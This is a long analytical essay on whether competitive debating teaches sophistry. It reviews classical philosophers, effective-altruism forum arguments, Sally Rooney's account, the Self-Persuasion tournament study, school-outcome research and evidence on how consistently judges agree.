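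Aristophanes based his comedy *Clouds*, first staged in 423 BC, on this charge. A man in debt wants his son to learn the weaker argument so that they can cheat their creditors. The son learns it, hits his father, and then argues that he was right to do so.

The phrase can also describe honest argument. The Greek words can mean "weaker" and "stronger" or "worse" and "better", and an argument may be weak only because nobody has made it properly. A lawyer whose innocent client looks guilty has to make the weaker argument the stronger. British Parliamentary judges reward something similar when a team argues an unpopular side well.

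This is a good defence of the lawyer, who found reasons that were there all along, but it doesn't defend the strong man, who only found something clever to say. Debaters practise both, because they sometimes draw a neglected case and sometimes a bad one. Whether rewarding persuasion teaches sophistry therefore depends a lot on whether the judge can tell a neglected reason from a clever excuse.

### Plato on persuading the ignorant

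In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept treatment when their doctor could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed for a public medical post, the assembly would choose the orator. Socrates replies that this works only on people who know no medicine. He points out that the orator knows none either, so an ignorant speaker is more persuasive than an expert to an ignorant audience.

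Socrates calls rhetoric a knack, not an art. A pastry cook has a knack for pleasing people but, unlike a doctor, can't explain what is good for them. He says the doctor would starve if the two competed before a jury of children.

By then Gorgias has already defended teachers of rhetoric by saying that nobody should blame a boxing teacher if a pupil goes home and hits his father. That seems right about blame, but Socrates is worried that an orator who means no harm can still leave an audience believing something false.

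The British Parliamentary rules are a better answer to Plato, because the judge decides as an ordinary intelligent voter would, and this voter is a careful adult who sees through fallacies, unlike the children on Plato's jury. But on most disputed facts, the voter is ignorant in the way Socrates meant. A judge who has to credit a turnout figure they know is false is in much the same position as a doctor on that jury who has agreed to vote as the children would.

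### Aristotle's defence of arguing both sides

Aristotle was Plato's student, but he thought people should learn to argue both sides of a question. In the *Rhetoric* he says this helps them see more clearly how things stand and answer somebody who argues unfairly. He adds that they should not use it to persuade anyone of what is bad. In the *Topics* he says that being able to raise difficulties on both sides makes it easier to tell what is true. He thought a sophist and an honest speaker could have the same ability and differ only in how they chose to use it.

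He was also optimistic about audiences. He thought people have "a natural disposition for the true" and that the true side of a question is generally easier to argue. If so, teaching everyone to argue should, on balance, help true claims win, because the speakers defending them will generally have better arguments to use.

Tournaments give up some of that advantage by choosing balanced motions, which leave out the questions on which the truth would be easiest to defend. Debaters also go further than Aristotle recommended, since they try to win with the bad case as well as understand it. A defender of debate can say that a win for the bad case harms no one because nobody acts on the ballot, but most modern critics worry about what the training does to the debater.

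### MacAskill's criticism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In *Projects I’d like to see*, MacAskill (2017), a philosopher who helped found the movement, proposed a replacement for university debating, which he called "antithetical to the EA approach to reasoning". He objected that debaters aim to defend a point of view rather than work out what is true, that they are combative rather than collaborative, and that rhetoric tends to matter more than evidence and logic.

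The criticism is only a few lines long, but it combines three claims that need different evidence. Debaters may learn to find reasons for a conclusion someone else has chosen. Judges may reward confidence, wit and polish. Winning may replace finding out what is true as the goal. These problems need not occur together, since a debater could be very good at rationalising despite a dull delivery, or charming and still open-minded.

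A former British Parliamentary debater replied on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2018. The reply is mostly about whether debating gives people useful skills and values, which the writer separates from the question of whether a debate is a good way to discover the truth about its motion. The writer suggests that debaters become humbler about their politics, more willing to consider strange ideas, and less inclined to think their opponents are bad people, but admits that some of this was untested and leaves the disadvantages of debating for another time. A commenter pointed out that a list of benefits was not quite in the spirit of the open-minded discussion the post had promised.

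The argument resumed in 2021 over the Effective Altruism Debate Championship, a tournament held online in October 2020. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had recommended $5,915 for the event, and the winning team chose a malaria charity to receive part of the money. *All of DL's Comments + Replies*, a page from the forum, records part of an exchange between DL, one of the organisers, and Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong.

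### Reasons for a fixed conclusion

A British Parliamentary team spends its preparation time working out how to defend its assigned side and has no reason to ask whether that side is right. Someone who does this every weekend gets quicker at it. The fear is that they will then do the same with their own beliefs, building a good case for whatever they want to believe and being convinced by it. They would be harder to correct than someone with no training, because they would have an answer to every objection.

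Debaters also learn not to concede. On the forum, a former British Parliamentary judge defending the activity admitted that it is rarely wise to back down, even on a point one is clearly losing. Debaters make "even if" statements instead. A speaker might argue that 16-year-olds would vote in large numbers and that, even if they didn't, lowering the voting age would still be fair. This is a reasonable way to organise a speech, but when people are trying to find something out together, it hides whether the speaker still believes the first point.

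The obvious reply is that someone who rationalises protects the same belief every time, whereas a debater may have to attack on Sunday what they defended on Saturday. The former judge described better debaters convincing them of a claim and then, just as thoroughly, of its opposite. This made the judge suspicious of the feeling of being convinced, especially after giving a speech for one side.

This is the best reply to the first claim. Rationalising works only on people who treat their own eloquence as evidence, and the former judge had stopped doing so. The judge also thought they had learned to produce strong arguments against their own beliefs, which novices often can't do. A novice committed to either socialism or free markets may be unable to think of a single argument for the other.

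But hearing two convincing cases can also lead debaters to treat every question as equally grey. Habryka thought this happened to many of them, and that they stopped having beliefs about the topic or stopped thinking it was their job to decide which side is right. Debaters who give up on deciding avoid rationalising, but they don't get better at finding the truth. The 2018 reply also acknowledged that debaters might become more modest than the evidence warrants.

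Another worry is that speakers come to believe what they say. *Self-Persuasion*, a study of debaters at two international competitions, found that their factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to defend. The former judge thought this worry made little sense because debaters know that their sides are random, but was probably too quick to dismiss it.

Defenders also say that debaters learn to state opposing views fairly. The former judge said that debating had taught them to repeat an opponent's argument about as eloquently as the opponent had made it. They compared this to an "ideological Turing test", in which a person explains a view so well that listeners can't tell them from somebody who holds it. This skill is much less common than people think. But a sophist needs it too, since it is easier to mislead people if one knows what they find convincing. It counts against the charge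 of sophistry only if debaters keep using it when nobody is scoring them. In Gamba (2025), people who debated against their own view felt less hostile to the other side weeks later, whether or not they had won. This is some encouragement, since less hostility would presumably make people fairer, though it isn't the same as fairness.

### Confidence, wit and polish

The novelist Sally Rooney was the top-ranked speaker at the 2013 European debating championship, at 22. In *Even if you beat me*, an essay that Electric Literature dates to 2015, she recalls that in her early seasons judges most often called her "passionate" and "forceful", though she had wanted to be aloof and cerebral. Every weekend she was "faking conviction" for whichever side she was given, and judges appeared to like it.

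Rooney also writes that judges advised women about their tone of voice, speed and passion, while they typically advised men only about their arguments. British Parliamentary judges are not supposed to credit passion for its own sake. If she is right, some of them did so anyway, and cared about it more when judging women.

Her most damaging story is about the European championship in Belgrade, when she was 21. Her quarter-final motion was about the secession of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of Bosnia and Herzegovina. She knew almost nothing about Bosnia, and her partner had brought some handwritten notes. The audience included Serbian debaters, and the pair "fabricated the history of their region" with what she calls composed self-assurance and went through to the semi-final.

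Rooney doesn't say what the other teams argued or whether the judges believed the invented history, so her team may have won on other points. But making up facts about a recent war did not stop them from winning. Socrates complained of much the same thing, except that some of the listeners here presumably knew the history was false.

Habryka had a similar reaction to what he said was the most-watched Worlds debate on YouTube, where the opening speaker used the audience's laughter to dismiss the other side. He found it more frightening than the policy debaters he had seen speaking too fast to follow, because he thought listeners could at least see that the fast talkers were playing a game. Another commenter said they learned nothing from watching three of the speeches. They noticed that one speaker won applause for crediting redistribution with China's escape from poverty, when industrial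 growth had much more to do with it.

Applause doesn't decide who wins a debate, though, and the most popular video is a poor sample because people share speeches that make them laugh. The former judge argued that the definition of the ordinary intelligent voter was written to be hard to exploit, but admitted that judges sometimes reward a line that only gets a cheer. Another debater said that British Parliamentary judging leaves judges very little room to reward confidence, at least in theory.

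These replies are mainly about what judges are told to do, while Rooney was describing what they did. Hers is only one person's account, but citing the rules doesn't refute it. To test it, someone would have to give judges the same arguments with different delivery and see whether the rankings changed. The replies do answer the claim that debating officially rewards polish, except in World Schools debating, where judges mark style separately.

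### When winning becomes the goal

Habryka's main objection was that debating has little protection against Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Judges' scores are supposed to measure good argument, but in Habryka's view competitors learn to exploit the scoring in ways that have little to do with whether an argument makes sense. He described a friend, a national-level policy debater, who won several important rounds by telling stories about pirates for about 15 minutes, then arguing that debating was so broken that everyone would be better off learning interesting history, like the pirate facts they had just heard.

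Several people objected that this was policy debate and that the championship had used the British Parliamentary format, where they had seen nothing like it. The formats do differ a great deal, but Habryka then watched some British Parliamentary debates and said most of his concerns still applied.

DL conceded that many debates do not reach the truth, and blamed complicated topics and the lack of time. Habryka denied that time was the problem. He wrote that he and some friends could make solid progress on a complicated question in an hour, but would probably come out of an hour of competitive debating with worse beliefs. The real disagreement seems to be over whether the obstacle is time or the incentive to win. A longer debate will help if the obstacle is time, but otherwise it only gives people more time to follow the incentive.

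The incentive against changing one's mind is particularly hard to defend. The Prindle Institute, writing about political debates, observes that changing one's mind is sometimes the most reasonable response to an argument, but that it counts as losing in a debate. The penalty is more certain in a tournament, where a government speaker who said the opposition had convinced her would probably come last, even if she was right to be convinced.

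Some philosophers think opposition is unavoidable. According to *Argumentative Ethics*, Trudy Govier reasons that anyone who holds a belief must think that people who deny it are mistaken, which makes those people opponents on that belief. Govier also thinks that having opponents is good for arguers. But two scientists can be opponents in this sense and both be delighted when an experiment settles the matter. Govier's argument shows that disagreement is normal, which MacAskill had not denied, but it doesn't show that one side should be rewarded for winning.

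A more practical defence is that people who want to win have to learn things. When Rooney started debating, she didn't know where the Arab Spring was happening. She lost debates cheerfully, then made some disastrous attempts to bluff, and "eventually" she "just started reading the news". A forum commenter who had debated at school and college granted that finding the truth always counts for less than winning, but thought debaters spend 90% of their time on difficult questions where the best arguments are often the true ones. Competition can make people study, but it can also teach them to bluff when they haven't.

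Another commenter, who had debated for four years at an American college, thought the search for truth mattered less than learning to justify one's values. In ordinary life a person can say the government should fund the arts because art is good, but in a round the other team will say the money could have gone to healthcare and estimate how many people will die without it. The other team will then win unless the first team can explain why art matters enough, a comparison debaters call weighing.

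People who have never had to compare art with healthcare do learn something from this, but it mostly doesn't answer the charge of sophistry. The same debater may be assigned the other side next week and argue that a society has to value more than survival. They will have learned to make either comparison sound compelling, and the estimate of deaths may be no more reliable than Rooney's history of Bosnia.

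### Seo's defence

Bo Seo, a former coach of Harvard's debating union who has won two world championships, is the most prominent recent defender of debating. *Good Arguments* (Seo, 2022) presents debate as a way to learn to listen as well as to speak. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Seo says that debating taught him to see empathy as "a series of actions". For example, debaters preparing for a round may write out the best arguments for the other team, which they can do whether or not they sympathize with people who hold that view.

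Rooney did much the same work and was less sure what it had done for her. She and other ambitious debaters read about police brutality and sexual violence, which many of them would never experience. She wondered whether this had made her more empathetic or only confirmed the idea that if she were clever and competitive enough she "could speak for anyone". By the end she found it "depressing and vaguely immoral" to think up what oppressed people should do about their oppression.

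Their accounts are compatible. Seo describes what a debater can do with the other side's arguments, and Rooney describes how easily someone can do it without caring about the people concerned. Both were champions, so neither is a typical debater. A review in Bar News, the magazine of barristers in New South Wales, complains that a small and privileged group has largely dominated competitive debating since the eighteenth century. If debaters reason or listen well, this may be partly due to their schooling.

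Seo calls debate a toolkit in Harvard Law School's *Up for debate*, and says it "is not the only way in which we should disagree." At the University of Virginia's Batten School, he said that arguments outside tournaments are less about winning than about listening, and suggested asking the other person, "What will it take for me to convince you?" That is good advice, but a tournament judge gives no marks for asking it. His defence works best for people who take the skills without the competition, as he recommends, whereas MacAskill was objecting to the competition.

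### Would an anti-debate be better?

As an alternative, MacAskill proposed the "anti-debate", in which two people state their views on a topic and then discuss it in public. A panel scores them on the quality and breadth of their arguments, how well they understand the opposite view, whether their confidence fits the evidence, and whether they are willing to change their minds.

Limberg and Barnes (2019), in *What Our Politics Needs Now*, turned this into a format for politicians. They imagine Andrew Yang explaining his plan for a universal basic income to Elizabeth Warren. She gets two points for two questions that help her understand it and loses one for a question meant as an attack. She can't raise objections until he confirms that she has understood the plan. Later he loses a point for proposing to agree to disagree. They win or lose together, depending on whether they reach a threshold.

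People could learn to exploit these rules as well. Suppose two participants each think a policy is 60% likely to work. One says so at the start and, having heard nothing new, still thinks so at the end. The other falsely claims at the start to be 90% sure, then comes down to 60% during the discussion. The panel will probably give the second participant more credit for changing their mind.

The panel also has to decide how much confidence the evidence justifies. To do that it must form its own view of the question, so a participant who knows more than the panel may lose marks for being right. Limberg and Barnes make this worse by deducting a point for refusing to agree, since some disagreements are worth keeping. The same list of MacAskill's projects includes groups that bet real money on forecasts. Persuasiveness can't make a forecast correct, but most motions never resolve as clearly as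 forecasts do.

None of this makes ordinary debating better, and an antidebate at least doesn't penalise people for admitting a mistake. Perspectiva, a British organisation, has proposed an antidebate that would be both collaborative and competitive. Ethics bowls are already similar in that teams discuss a case without being assigned a side, and judges give credit for thoughtfulness. *The virtues of Ethics Bowl* associates the contest with habits such as intellectual humility and open-mindedness.

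*Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* describes a looser experiment with ten-minute debates, in which a king or queen sets the topic, two knights argue about it and a fool asks questions. The organiser hoped to move status away from the debaters, and thought the knights cared less about their own positions than people in other quick debates did. That was only an impression, but other organisers could easily try the format.

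### Dividing the work among advocates

According to the 2018 reply, one reason a competitive debate might find the truth better than an anti-debate is that people who have to defend a side will think of arguments they would have missed if they had been trying to be neutral. John Stuart Mill had developed the general idea in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that very few people could weigh both sides of a great practical question impartially, so society has to do it through a rough struggle between "combatants fighting under hostile banners".

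Suppose two people are advising a town on whether to build a reservoir. If both try to be neutral, they will probably read the same reports and stop when they feel fairly sure. If one of them has to argue against the reservoir, she will keep looking for longer and may find the old survey showing that the valley leaks. In that case, the town knows more than it would have if she had been neutral. Whether this works depends on who hears the two cases and what the advocates can hide. Economists have studied these conditions with formal models.

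This answers MacAskill's complaint that debaters aim to defend a view, because a group can be looking for the truth even if none of its advocates is. The charge that debating teaches sophistry remains unanswered, because it concerns how years of making one-sided cases affect the debater.

Mill acknowledged that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and thought it benefited "the calmer and more disinterested bystander" rather than the partisans. He also wanted people to hear arguments from those who "actually believe them", which complicates a defence of assigned sides. But he accepted a devil's advocate when an important truth had no real opponents left.

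A tournament has few bystanders of the kind Mill had in mind. The judges might well learn something about the voting age, but they have to agree on a ranking and then go to another round.

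## What does debating do to debaters' beliefs and reasoning?

Tournaments make it fairly easy to test one part of the sophistry charge, that debaters come to believe the case they have to make. This is hard to study elsewhere because people usually choose what to argue for. A campaigner who overestimates the benefits of immigration may have done so long before joining the campaign. At a tournament, the draw assigns people to sides at random. If the two sides' beliefs then differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment must have caused the difference.

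In *Self-Persuasion*, the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele took advantage of this by surveying debaters at four British Parliamentary tournaments, two held in Munich and Rotterdam in spring 2019 and two held online in late 2020 and early 2021. 473 debaters from 58 countries answered questions about 19 motions. They were about 21 on average and had been debating for more than two years. The researchers sponsored the tournaments, and the organisers let them hand out a survey between the end of preparation and the first speech.

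### Measuring what debaters believe

Debaters answered one survey before hearing any motions. In each round, they answered another after their 15 minutes of preparation and a third after the debate, before the judges announced the ranking.

One set of questions was about facts that would help one side's case. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, this would have helped the government, the side arguing for the motion.

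Debaters also stated their confidence in each side of the motion by estimating the chance that government teams would come first in at least half of the parallel debates on the same motion. The question left out their own debate so that they would rate the strength of the case and not their own talent.

Finally, the debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such as a group campaigning for free movement. They chose from nine possible splits, and the researchers paid out on a randomly selected choice.

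The researchers rewarded accuracy on the first two measures so that debaters would report what they believed, even when it didn't support their team. A debater who gave a statement a probability of *r*% won a prize with probability 1 − (*R* − *r*/100)², where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A debater who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true has, on average, a 76% chance of the prize if they report 60%, but a 72% chance if they report 80% to support their team.

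### The gap between the two sides

The two sides had almost identical factual beliefs before the motions came out, but their beliefs differed after 15 minutes of preparation. The table shows how much further government debaters leaned towards the government side than opposition debaters did. The standard errors, in brackets, show how much each figure could vary by chance. A gap of more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be luck.

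| Gap between the sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 (1.1) | 5.1 (1.3) |
| Confidence in the side (percentage points) | 5.9 (1.0) | 7.9 (1.3) |
| Charity gifts (steps between the nine splits) | 0.097 (0.097) | 0.200 (0.095) |

Each of these figures is the gap between two sides that probably moved in opposite directions, so the typical debater moved by less. At the online tournaments, judges, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions, and their average fell between the two sides' averages.

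There is no clear sign that an hour of hearing the other side's arguments brought debaters' views closer together again. The gap in factual beliefs shrank by about 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The gap in confidence appears to have grown by two points in the table, but the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments. The gap there had started at 6.9, so the real rise was about one point. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

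Debaters paid some attention to their opponents' arguments. At the online tournaments, they could list an average of 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it. Their factual beliefs also seemed less tied to their politics afterwards. Before the debate, having politics that matched the government side was associated with a lean of 4.6 points towards the facts that favoured that side (standard error 1.4). After the debate, the lean was only 1.4 points (standard error 1.6). This is encouraging for defenders of debating, but the estimates are imprecise, and much of the fall could be due to chance.

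The evidence from charity gifts is weaker. The 2019 version of *Self-Persuasion*, based on the first two tournaments, reported that debaters gave more to causes that fitted their side. The online tournaments showed no such pattern before the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that debaters rushed the question, which was the last and most complicated in the survey. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

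The study is better evidence that debaters misjudge the facts and the strength of their case than that they adopt the cause, because none of its three measures directly records whether they think the motion is right. The factual questions are often about minor statistics. The confidence question is about what judges will reward, which debaters could overestimate without coming to believe in their side. The charity donations come closest to measuring a moral view, and they shifted least.

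### Comparison with the laboratory

Laboratory experiments usually find much bigger effects. To compare them, Schwardmann and colleagues divided each effect by the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much the answers vary. The effects they measured before the debate were 0.26 for facts, 0.23 for confidence and 0.05 for charity, an average of 0.18. The seven laboratory studies for which they could calculate this figure averaged 0.87, nearly five times as much. Without the charity question, the ratio would be about three and a half.

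Many of these laboratory tasks were unlike debating. In one, pairs argued over a fictitious trial. Some people learned their side before reading the case materials, and others learned it afterwards. Those who already knew their side disagreed more about what settlement would be fair, presumably because they had read the materials as advocates. A later replication found an effect about half as large. In the two laboratory studies where people had to convince others that they had scored highly on a test, the effects were 0.31 and 0.11, similar to those among debaters.

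Journals also tend to publish striking results, and laboratory researchers can pick topics likely to produce them. The difference may therefore mostly reflect laboratory figures that are too high, so it isn't good evidence that debating protects people from self-persuasion. Even within the tournaments, results varied a great deal by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

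### What experience and money changed

Debaters with less than the median experience had a factual gap of 10.0 points, compared with about 4.1 for the rest. Splitting debaters by past success instead of years of experience gives almost the same result. The gap in confidence was about six points in both experience groups.

The veterans had a smaller factual gap than the less experienced debaters, the opposite of what we would expect if arguing for assigned sides made people steadily more credulous about their own cases. This fits the former British Parliamentary judge's suggestion that debaters learn to distrust the feeling of being convinced. But experience was not randomly assigned. People who are easily carried away by their own speeches may lose more often and quit, so the veterans could be more sceptical even if debating taught them nothing.

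At the online tournaments, the researchers also set the prize for accuracy at either €5 or €50. The factual gap was 7.5 points with the €5 prize and 8.1 with the €50 prize. The confidence gap fell from 9.0 to 5.0 with the larger prize, but this difference has a standard error of 2.6 and could be due to chance.

Offering ten times the money could have reduced debaters' bias by a fairly large amount without the change being detected, because the standard error on the change in the factual gap is about three points. The larger prize also penalized bias only slightly. Judges had a 69% chance of winning it, against 65% for debaters, so on this comparison being biased cost a debater about €2 per question at the higher stake. Only two answers per debater actually paid out.

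Judges at the online tournaments evidently expected debaters to be persuaded by their own cases. When the researchers asked them to guess how each side would answer, they predicted, on average, a gap between the sides of 10.5 points on factual questions, while the real gap was 7.8. For confidence, they predicted a gap of 7.7, and the real gap was 7.2.

About 19% of the debaters who answered a question about the study's purpose guessed it correctly, and they might have responded the way they thought the researchers wanted. The *Online Appendix for “Self-Persuasion”* (2022) repeats the analysis without these debaters, and the gaps before the debate hardly change.

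### Does believing the case help a debater win?

The evolutionary theorists William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because a sincere speaker is more convincing. If they are right, tournaments reward self-persuasion, and telling debaters to resist it would put them at a disadvantage.

In a study by Schwardmann and colleagues, judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs fitted their assigned side. An increase of one standard deviation in that fit was associated with an increase of about 0.03 (standard error 0.017) in the study's measure of speaking performance. This falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call it only indicative. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models.

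When beliefs are measured just before the debate, their correlation with performance could easily arise because good arguments make debaters more confident. A debater who thinks of a brilliant argument during preparation will probably become more confident and also give a better speech, even if the confidence itself didn't help.

The researchers therefore also used beliefs from the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions. The draw then decided at random whether a debater's beliefs matched their side, and the correlation was about the same size. This is better evidence, but it still doesn't separate the effect of belief from the effect of knowledge. Someone who already thinks that free movement has been bad for Britain has probably read more articles saying so, and will have more to say if they are assigned that side.

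### Self-persuasion without self-deception

Another possible explanation is that debaters spend 15 minutes finding arguments for their own side and then forget how one-sided the search was. Before the debate, they could list almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that nothing else affects both the arguments people list and what they believe.

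Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, propose an experiment to separate the two explanations. They would pay some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and pay the rest only to summarise the arguments on one side. The summarisers would have nobody to convince and so no reason to fool themselves. If their beliefs move as much as the persuaders' do, exposure to one-sided arguments is enough to explain the effect. The published paper, which Rand lists under 2025, is titled *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*.

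What a debating society could do about this bias depends on its cause. If debaters need to believe their side in order to win, rewarding wins also rewards the bias. If the bias comes only from reading one side's arguments, a coach could have debaters write out the other side's case after every round, which might remove the bias without making them less likely to win. Nobody has shown that this works, and the tournament results suggest caution, because hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did not clearly close the gap.

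### How long does it last?

On the second day of the online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions from the opening survey. The gap was still 4.1 points (standard error 1.4), about 80% of its size right after the debates, even though the debaters had argued about other topics in between. The researchers could not follow up with anyone after that.

Other experiments suggest that arguing for a view can have a longer effect. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political survey, then presented the altered answers as their own. Participants corrected only half of the changes. A week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and considerably more so if they had also given reasons for them. Unlike debaters, who know their side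 was assigned by a draw, these participants thought they were explaining their own opinions.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) studied something closer to debating in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*. They had 203 people, mostly students, defend either their own view or the opposite one, in an online chat debate or in writing. To win, participants had to persuade other participants both that their argument was better and that they believed it. Those who defended the opposite view moved towards it or towards the middle, by 0.51 standard deviations after a debate and 0.91 after writing. Some of the movement remained two to six weeks later.

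Debating and writing are not strictly comparable in this study because the researchers ran all the debate sessions before the writing sessions. If the effect is real, it poses a problem for both sides of the argument about sophistry. Believing something because a coin toss assigned you to defend it is a poor way to form opinions, but for a committed partisan, a push towards the other side may well be an improvement.

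A student who debates every week gets many such pushes in random directions, so they shouldn't add up to a political bias. They could still leave the student wrong about many particular facts. In policy debate, where the same student argues both sides of one resolution all year, the pushes might cancel out. The tournament experiments can't show whether they do, because British Parliamentary debaters argue each motion only once.

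### Critical thinking and school results

The evidence that debating benefits people comes mostly from tests and school records. A 1999 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies on whether communication courses and "forensics", the American term for competitive speech and debate, improve critical thinking. In tests of critical thinking, people typically judge whether a conclusion follows from a passage or identify an argument's assumptions.

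Across all kinds of training, the correlation with critical thinking was 0.18 in studies that followed students over time and 0.20 in studies that compared groups at a single point. Forensics had the largest effect of any activity. Allen and colleagues described the overall effect, which is modest but useful, as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability. That figure refers to the share of students who would score in the top half, not to the scores themselves. With a correlation of 0.18, about 59% of trained students would score in the top half, compared with 41% of untrained ones, and 59 is 44% more than 41.

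Students who join a debate team probably like arguing and may already be good at it, so comparing them with other students exaggerates the benefit of debating. Following the same students over time accounts for differences that existed at the start, but it still exaggerates the benefit if students who volunteer would have improved faster anyway.

Schueler and Larned (2023) did more to address this in *Interscholastic policy debate promotes critical thinking and college-going*. They used ten years of records on 3,515 policy debaters in Boston's public schools, most of them from low-income families. The debaters did start out with better reading scores and attendance than their classmates, so Schueler and Larned compared each student's results in years on the team with the same student's results in other years. Fixed traits such as family background therefore could not explain the difference.

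Students' reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in years when they debated, about two-thirds of a normal year's progress. The weakest readers gained the most, at 0.24. In Education Next's *Resolved*, Schueler and Larned report gains of 0.10 on comprehension and analysis questions and 0.06 on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. They also report that maths scores barely changed, and take this as a sign that debating itself was responsible for the reading gains, since a student who was simply becoming more diligent would probably have improved at maths too.

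This is a good check, but it doesn't exclude every alternative. A 15-year-old who suddenly becomes interested in politics might join the debate team and start reading newspapers in the same year, and the newspapers would improve their reading but not their maths.

Schueler and Larned could not compare students with themselves on graduation and college, which happen only once, so they compared debaters with similar students at schools that had no team. Among debaters, 80% finished high school within five years, compared with 68% of the others, and 53% went on to college, compared with 41%. Self-selection is a more serious problem here because the comparison group includes many teenagers who would never have given up their weekends to debate, and a willingness to do that probably predicts going to college. Schueler and Larned acknowledge that selection could explain some or all of these differences.

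### Better reasoning and honest reasoning

Students who score higher on a reading test have become better at finding the evidence for a claim in a passage. This improvement is valuable, and it is evidence against the view that debating only teaches tricks. But the test does not measure whether students would rather be right or win, and a rise in critical-thinking scores does not show that debaters care more about truth. Schueler and Larned want future studies to measure whether debaters can tell fact from opinion and take another person's perspective.

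The tournament experiments have a similar limit. They find that debaters slightly misjudge the evidence for a side assigned to them by draw, but they don't test whether debaters also rationalise the beliefs they already held. To test that, researchers would have to show debaters and comparable non-debaters good evidence against something they believed, and compare how many in each group changed their minds.

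None of these studies measures lying, either. The nearest evidence comes from people who were not debaters. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had people record true and false video messages about news events. Most chose to send the true message when their task was to persuade viewers, even though they would earn more by lying, but most lied for the money when they did not have to persuade anyone. Participants wrongly expected the truth to be more believable.

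This is mildly reassuring about rewarding persuasion, since wanting to convince people kept most of the speakers honest. But it did so only because they were wrong about what convinces people, and debaters get far more feedback on that than most people do. Rooney and a debating partner, for example, invented the history of Bosnia and went through to a semi-final. A debating society with too many applicants could admit new members by lottery, then run the same experiment on all the applicants a year later. If those admitted lied more than those who lost the lottery, debating would be the likely cause.

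## How reliably do people and language models judge debates?

Debaters learn from their ballots, so what they learn depends partly on whether judges reward the same things consistently. If a second judge would often have picked a different winner, debaters are partly learning from noise. Even when judges agree, they may share a prejudice, which debaters then learn to appeal to.

### How often judges agree

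Tournaments produce many verdicts but little evidence of how much judges agree, because usually only one judge or panel hears each round. British Parliamentary panels also discuss the round before they rank the teams, which hides any initial disagreement. *DBATES* (Sen, Naven and colleagues, 2021) collected 717 speeches from the 2019 North American championships, where three to seven judges heard each debate. Each judge was supposed to score every speech, but the organisers published only the averages, and an average of 80 could come from three scores of 80 or from scores of 72, 80 and 88.

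The gap in the evidence is old. *Inter-Judge Agreement*, a conference paper on two national tournaments in individual speaking events in 1990, noted how little anyone had written on the subject.

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa rather than a simple percentage, which is misleading because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). It is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts.

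Two people judging the same arguments may agree little more often than chance. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments, each pair defending the same side of the same case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs. Chance alone would have produced about 90 agreements, so kappa was only 0.116. All the arguments came from capable language models and concerned hard cases, so judges would probably agree much more about a debate between mismatched teams. But tournaments tend to match teams with similar records, which makes their later rounds more like the graduates' task.

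A tournament can be fairly reliable even if the verdicts in single rounds are not. Suppose each judge picks the better of two teams 70% of the time, and judges make mistakes independently. A majority of three judges will then pick the better team 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. More rounds help in the same way, but neither more judges nor more rounds will correct a mistake that all the judges share.

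### Do judges favour a side or a kind of speaker?

Scott (1954), in *The Objectivity of Debate Judges*, tested the most common complaint, that judges vote for the side they already agree with. The 44 college coaches who judged at a University of Nebraska tournament in February 1951 filled in a questionnaire at registration, giving their opinion on the season's question and their years of experience. Scott found that their opinions had no significant effect on their 158 decisions or their 632 ratings of debaters, even when he compared the judges who most strongly disagreed with each other. Less experienced judges were no more biased, though they gave more very high and very low ratings.

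With 158 decisions, Scott could have missed a bias large enough to matter. If 60 decisions came from supporters of the resolution and 60 from opponents, the groups' rates of voting affirmative would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. The questionnaire may also have reminded coaches to be careful. Scott called his evidence strong but not conclusive, which seems to overstate its strength.

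Speaking order is harder to study because position affects both what a team can do and how judges see it. For *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected 22 British Parliamentary knockout debates to test an automated judge. Human judges had chosen one winner in six of the debates and two in the other 16, because two teams advance from the earlier knockout rounds. If position made no difference, each of the four positions would have had about 9.5 winners. The opening opposition had 16, each government position had eight, and the closing opposition had six.

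The opening opposition's total is almost three standard deviations above the total expected by chance. Motions that favoured the opposition can't fully explain this, because the closing opposition did worst. Judges might overrate the opening opposition, or it might be a good position to speak from. The sample is small and includes only debates with usable recordings.

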